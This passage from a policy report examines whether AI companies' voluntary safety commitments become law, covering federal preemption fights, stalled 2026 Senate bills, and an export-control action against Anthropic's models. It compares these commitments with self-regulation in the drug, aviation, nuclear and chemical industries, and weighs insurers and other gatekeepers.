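Congress could end these state laws by preempting them. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, though federal law would prevail even without that clause. The effect of preemption would depend on what Congress put in place of the state rules. When Congress preempted state laws on clinical trial reporting in 2007, it also expanded the national registry and required companies to post results there. If it had only blocked the state laws, most of what remained would have been the drug companies' promises.

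The first major proposal on AI, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to pass through a budget bill in 2025, would have done little more than stop states from regulating it. The National Association of Manufacturers and the National Retail Federation supported the proposal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The manufacturers said they wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". An opponent quoted in the Congressional Record (2025) replied that states could not go ten years without power to act on harms they saw, and that Congress could solve the problem by passing a national law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, Roll Call (2025) reported.

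The administration then tried to discourage state laws without new legislation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to limit their access to some federal funds, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself, so the administration would need to persuade a court that the law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026) noted that the order could itself face legal challenges.

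Later proposals offered more in return for preempting state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years and create a federal framework. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but give companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. It would also let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). California can't block a model under SB 53, so the draft was stronger in at least one respect than the state law it would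 override.

Preemption counts as evidence that voluntary commitments are standing in for law only if nothing replaces the state rules. The 2025 proposal included no replacement, but the Senate draft of September 2026 does.

### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents at AI companies, Congress briefly seemed ready to act. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go.

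Two other senators, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). When the bill was first proposed, CircleID reported that it would require developers of high-risk models to submit safety data to a federal evaluation program and bar them from deploying a model unless they complied.

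Senators Mark Warner of Virginia and Brian Schatz of Hawaii, both Democrats, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on September 24. The bill would require companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. Warner planned to seek unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing," he told reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*).

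Warner made the request on September 29, the day company leaders signed the White House accord. Cruz blocked the bill by objecting, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The coincidence doesn't show that the accord stopped the bill. Warner had predicted failure five days before. Any one of 100 senators could have blocked the request for unanimous consent, so its failure doesn't show how many would have voted for the bill. The larger bipartisan effort had also stalled by then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published before dawn that day, quoted Cruz as saying that he and his Democratic partner, Amy Klobuchar, did not yet agree on a bill. Any committee action would have to wait until after the November election.

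Legislation faced other obstacles, none of which depended on anyone believing that the companies' promises were good enough. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Duball (2026) counted only 33 working days left in the year, as of July 21, when both chambers would be in session. An earlier Semafor report on lobbying found that some Republicans who distrust technology companies did not want to give AI firms anything like a win, while many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

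Warner's record suggests that promises can also lead a legislator to want more. As chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, he praised companies for joining the Biden administration's voluntary commitments and urged them to do more, according to Royal Examiner's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures*. By July 2026 he was proposing mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported.

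The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bills that it hasn't passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What officials and companies say about turning the accord into law

People who agreed to the accord or helped arrange it disagree about whether a law should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean he considered the job done. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing".

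The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to turn the agreement into a law or regulation. This commits the administration and the companies to little, because the accord names no condition, such as a missed deadline or a further break-in, that would lead to a law. Each signer can therefore support legislation in principle and oppose every actual bill.

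At the end of September, California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI and said the state was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the attorney general sued OpenAI under laws much older than any AI commitment, so the accord did little to shield the company from existing law.

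### Voluntary access and the export order

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to certain advanced models before release, so officials can check them for national security and cybersecurity threats. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) adds that the order gives companies no legal protection in return for taking part.

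Within days, the government showed that it could act without a company's consent. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. BBB National Programs links the action to concerns about the models' cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

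Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from certain foreign users, and officials don't normally use them to decide whether a product is safe to sell at home. But a company that offers a model over the internet can't easily tell which users are foreign, so an order limiting foreign access can make it impractical to offer the model to anyone. This may be why Anthropic's models went offline for all users.

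Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days will hand over its next model when asked, whatever the order says about voluntary participation. The GPT-5.6 case supports this, since the government got what it wanted from OpenAI just by asking. Five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026).

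The arrangement could still be called voluntary. The executive order imposes no penalty for declining, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the access framework in July and suggested edits, according to a Politico report that Fortune cites. Companies may also want the review, because government experts can find flaws that their own staff have missed. One export order and one request don't prove that every company would suffer for refusing.

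The consequences of refusing a commitment help show how close it is to law. In 2023, a company that refused to sign the White House commitments faced bad publicity at most. A company that refuses to sign the EU code has to prove its compliance another way. A large developer that refuses to publish a framework in California breaks the law. Nobody outside the government can say what happens to a company that refuses the June framework, because officials announced in August that they had finished it but didn't disclose its contents. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that they were still refusing to release details.

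The federal arrangement is therefore poorly described as voluntary, but it isn't quite licensing either. In an ordinary licensing system, such as FDA drug approval, the agency publishes what an applicant must show, makes a formal decision and lets the applicant challenge it. Companies dealing with the June framework have had to cooperate without public criteria or a clear way to appeal. They may have less freedom than under a voluntary commitment and less protection from arbitrary decisions than under a licensing law.

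BBB National Programs distinguishes letting officials examine a model from accountability, which it argues requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its promises. The organization runs self-regulation programs for other industries and could benefit if AI companies adopted one. But the distinction is sound, because if officials examine a model in secret and the company releases it, the public doesn't learn whether the company kept its promises.

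### Two readings of the record

The more hopeful reading is that voluntary commitments are an early stage of regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025), Wildeford describes how individual companies write policies, governments gather them into shared commitments, companies learn which practices work, and legislators then make those practices compulsory. SB 53 followed this sequence within eight months of its publication. Even before a law passes, a court may treat a common safety practice as the standard of reasonable care, so a company that ignores it could lose a negligence suit. This reading also explains Anthropic's support for SB 53 and Warner's move from praising promises to proposing compulsory tests.

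Wildeford's main example is aviation, where airlines' voluntary standards later became the basis for federal rules. But the US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft in 1926, when commercial flying was still young, so much of aviation's voluntary work was done under binding law. Wildeford also concedes that aviation had decades to develop its standards, and that AI may be moving too fast for this process.

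In the more skeptical reading, the promises limit what a law can contain, because legislators adopt what companies have already agreed to and drop the rest. This would explain why California moved from SB 1047 to SB 53, why New York removed its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and why OpenAI asked California to accept other agreements in place of the state's own rules. At the federal level, the accord lets officials who oppose regulation point to a safety policy without passing a statute. If Congress later preempted state laws without replacing them, the companies' promises would again be most of what remained.

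The skeptical reading is harder to reconcile with the Senate's 99–1 vote and with the timing in September 2026, when the talks stalled before anyone had signed the accord. The accord could still delay a law by making the subject seem less urgent, but it can't explain why Congress had passed nothing in the three years before it. The promises of 2023 and 2024 might have contributed to that inaction, but the arguments over SB 1047 and the reasons reported for the Senate's failure give little sign of it.

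The answer depends partly on the kind of promise. Promises to publish something have become law in California and will in New York, because most large companies were already publishing and officials can easily check whether they do. Promises to hold back a dangerous model have hardly become law in the United States. Such a promise is enforceable under California's SB 53 only if a company chooses to put it in its framework and leaves it there. Europe goes further, since companies that sign the EU code's safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's review.

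## How far the drug industry's record applies to AI

Drug and AI companies made some similar promises, but in very different circumstances. Five features of the drug industry affected how well its promises worked: a regulator could refuse to approve a drug, outsiders could count clinical trials, journals controlled publication, which companies wanted, registering a trial was cheap and simple, and drugs changed slowly. Most of these have no close equivalent in AI, which usually makes AI companies' promises harder to check or enforce.

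### How AI differs from drugs

No US agency routinely decides whether an AI model may go on sale. The FDA's power to refuse a drug gave drug companies good reason to maintain good relations with the agency, although it didn't directly enforce their promises. The FDA has similar power over AI in medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the FDA's accountability in this area as strong because the agency can order recalls, require new labels and withdraw a device's authorization. Of the six arrangements the paper compares, AI companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. Without a regulator, these commitments are easier to break, but they also matter more because often nobody else will check whether a model is safe.

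AI also has no equivalent of a trial registry, which makes AI companies' promises harder to check. The companies could agree to create one themselves.

Some promises demand more of a company than others. Registering a trial means filling in a form, and the company can still run the trial as planned. Publishing a safety framework takes almost as little effort, so the drug record is a fair guide to whether AI companies will keep that promise. Testing a model thoroughly, guarding its weights or delaying its release demands far more. Drug companies often failed to register or report trials even though doing so was easy, so AI companies are probably less likely to keep a more demanding promise under the same pressure.

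A drug's chemical formula stays the same after approval, but a company can change an AI model after testing it. Doctors can still use a trial result that arrives two months late, while a safety report that late may describe a model the company has already replaced. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices that use AI by letting companies get planned changes approved in advance. By early 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,250 AI devices, but none used generative AI, so it had not yet applied this approach to the kind of model that frontier companies build.

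AI companies release models so often that researchers could check a new promise against several releases within a year, if the companies published the relevant facts. By contrast, the first large count of results reported under the 2007 drug law came out eight years after the law passed.

### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI

Medical journals got drug companies to register their trials because the companies needed the journals, editors could easily check a registration date, and rival journals adopted the same rule. Several groups could try to put similar pressure on AI companies, but each has a weakness.

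| Possible gatekeeper | Does it control something companies need? | Is a safety condition easy to check? | Would rivals adopt the same rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large customers | Yes, revenue, but few could hurt a frontier company alone | Yes for a certificate, no for the model's actual safety | Possibly, if a term becomes standard in contracts |
| Cloud providers | Only for companies that rent computing power | Yes for the amount of computing, no for what the model can do | Difficult, because they compete for the same customers |
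| Insurers | Partly, since some customers want insured suppliers | Sometimes, but they lack good models of frontier risks | Not so far |
| Investors | Yes, money, unless others will supply it | Yes for whether an audit took place, no for its quality | Unlikely when many people want to invest |
| Government buyers | Only for companies that want public contracts | Yes, if an agency certifies suppliers | Yes within one government, harder between countries |

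Customer demand can spread a contract term quickly. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, suppliers from OpenAI to Adobe began offering within months to cover copyright claims against their customers, because they had to in order to compete. Those customers stood to lose money from copyright claims, but a business has much less reason to demand protection for strangers whose computers an AI agent might break into. Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market pressure helps prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers but does much less to prevent accidents that hurt outsiders.

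Insurers are the clearest example of a gatekeeper that had set safety conditions for AI by 2026. According to an article in Transformer, some smaller AI suppliers buy insurance to win business customers, and they must adopt the safeguards the insurer requires to get it. Staff of an AI insurer co-wrote the article and have an interest in the idea. The example is also limited to smaller suppliers, which need an insurer's backing more than a frontier company does.

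The largest AI companies are harder for insurers to influence. Trout, who also works for an AI insurer, estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage, and that companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay a claim of that size themselves. Trout assumes premiums average 2% to 3% of the amount insured. At 3%, $20 billion of coverage would cost $600 million a year. If an insurer doubled that price for a careless company, a company with revenue in the hundreds of billions could easily afford the extra $600 million, or it could go without insurance.

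Insurers are also reluctant to cover the worst AI accidents, and they can't offer a company a discount for reducing a risk they won't cover. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude, for example, failures of critical infrastructure. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a market split over coverage, with no clear standard. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

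Insurers have improved safety in other industries. According to the Institute for Law & AI, fire insurers encouraged people to build in brick when Philadelphia grew rapidly in the 1700s, and insurers later paid for safety standards for electrical equipment. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce model safety codes and set prices accordingly, which gives local governments a reason to adopt the same codes. AI insurers have no common code to grade companies against.

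AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an insurer would judge risk better than a verifier the developer hires, because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. This is an advantage over the auditors that companies will hire under the White House accord. But insurers want fewer successful claims, which doesn't always mean less harm. Trout cites cases in which insurers helped clients comply superficially or hide damaging information. Trout also expects insurers won't become effective gatekeepers for frontier AI unless a law requires companies to insure against catastrophes.

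Cloud providers have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to other AI companies but also develop their own models, so a strict safety rule could look like a way to hold back rivals. It also wouldn't reach a company that owns its data centers. A government can set one rule for all its agencies, which avoids the problem of competing gatekeepers, at least domestically. RAND, a research organization, lists authorizing AI developers for federal use as one possible model for improving AI security. This would resemble the journals' rule, since a company that refused could still operate but would lose access to something valuable.

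Any gatekeeper would also need evidence it could trust. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models once they are in use, rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four arrangements, partly because a company's technical certificate about its own model means little unless a trusted outsider can verify it. Accredited laboratories or independent auditors could provide that verification.

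### Aviation and nuclear power as alternatives

Critics could object that the drug industry is a poor precedent for AI. Its promises were mostly about information, while many AI promises are about preventing accidents. Hiding a drug trial can harm thousands of patients, but it doesn't threaten people who never took the drug. Aviation and nuclear power are more like AI in this respect, because one company's accident can kill bystanders and frighten the public away from the whole industry.

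In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) chose these two industries because groups of companies had been key to making both safer. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can be important in governing frontier AI, and make recommendations for regulators and for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.

Commercial aviation had about 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* suggests that AI companies need something like the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and officials work together. It argues that AI companies mostly work on safety separately and react to mistakes after they happen. But much of the cooperation in aviation took place under binding law, so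 cooperation can't explain all of the improvement in safety.

The nuclear example is more useful because it shows how an industry body can get its power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. US plant operators realized that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of about 20 INPO inspectors regularly visit each plant. INPO then grades every plant at a conference of utility chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. A chief executive whose plant is badly run therefore has to face other executives whose businesses that plant endangers.

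INPO has been able to get companies to do costly things. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports. It had two sources of power besides peer pressure:

- **Insurance.** The operators jointly own an insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO and uses its inspections in setting their premiums.
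- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to close. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

Shared financial risk wasn't enough by itself to make operators form an effective safety body. Trout notes that a 1975 law already required them to help pay for each other's major accidents, but they would owe the money only after an accident. They didn't form an effective safety body until after a disaster.

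AI companies share some of the features that helped INPO. There are only a few frontier companies, and a disaster at one could damage them all. But they compete much more fiercely than the utilities did, and no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees them. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning, but says it is still very far from resembling INPO.

Aviation and nuclear power are also a biased sample because people study them as examples of successful self-regulation. They can show how an industry body can succeed, but not how often industry bodies do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on domestic AI safety rules as quite optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other industries. Studying a less successful program helps test that optimism.

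### What happened under Responsible Care

The US chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Much like the nuclear operators, chemical companies acted because the public blamed the whole industry. The main US trade group required its members to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member called the group's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The group could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

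King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used data on toxic releases that US law requires factories to report, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. The sample included 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

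The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, but they also polluted more than similar firms. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before the program. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the program look like a success.

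The evidence that the program made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that controlled for lasting differences between firms, members still did worse relative to similar firms, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This method depends on firms joining or leaving the program, and few did after 1990. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. And the program covered safety as well as pollution, so it could have prevented accidents that the study didn't measure.

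In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) also found high pollution among members. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and, after correcting statistically for firms' choice to join, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants.

King and Lenox suggest that a code can backfire because membership makes companies look alike to outsiders, so a polluter can hide among cleaner firms and face less pressure to improve. AI commitments have attracted companies somewhat differently, since the first firms to sign the White House commitments scored better than later signers. But AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that each company sets its own limits and judges its own compliance.

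Responsible Care later added outside certification, so it partially tests whether auditors can make a weak code effective. The evidence is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' plants still had higher emissions than other plants, and that introducing certification in 2005 didn't measurably change how fast members' emissions fell relative to nonmembers'. In a later article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This fits the nuclear case, where INPO had both inspectors and the backing of a regulator.

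### Promises to publish and promises to hold back

The drug industry's record applies most directly to promises to disclose. An AI company's promise to publish a safety report resembles a drug company's promise to publish a trial. In both cases, the company knows things about its product that outsiders don't, and it may have to reveal something embarrassing but can still sell the product. The drug evidence therefore gives good reason to expect large gaps in AI reporting when nobody can respond to a company's failure to report by withholding something it wants.

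Drug companies made no promise comparable to pausing development or withholding a dangerous model, so we can't use their record to estimate how often AI companies would keep one. An AI company would also lose much more from a pause than from a report, so a gatekeeper that wanted it to pause would have to threaten it with an even bigger loss.

The plants that closed at INPO's urging are a closer precedent. But King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited economic competition in the nuclear industry. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs lost money but was unlikely to lose its customers for good, whereas an AI company that stops for six months might lose them permanently.

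AI companies could reduce this risk by agreeing to pause together, but competition law makes that difficult. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far companies can punish one another for breaking a shared code. An agreement among rivals to delay new products could raise similar legal problems, even if its purpose were safety. Trout argues that the government could permit AI companies to cooperate on safety by passing a law that requires them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they owned together.
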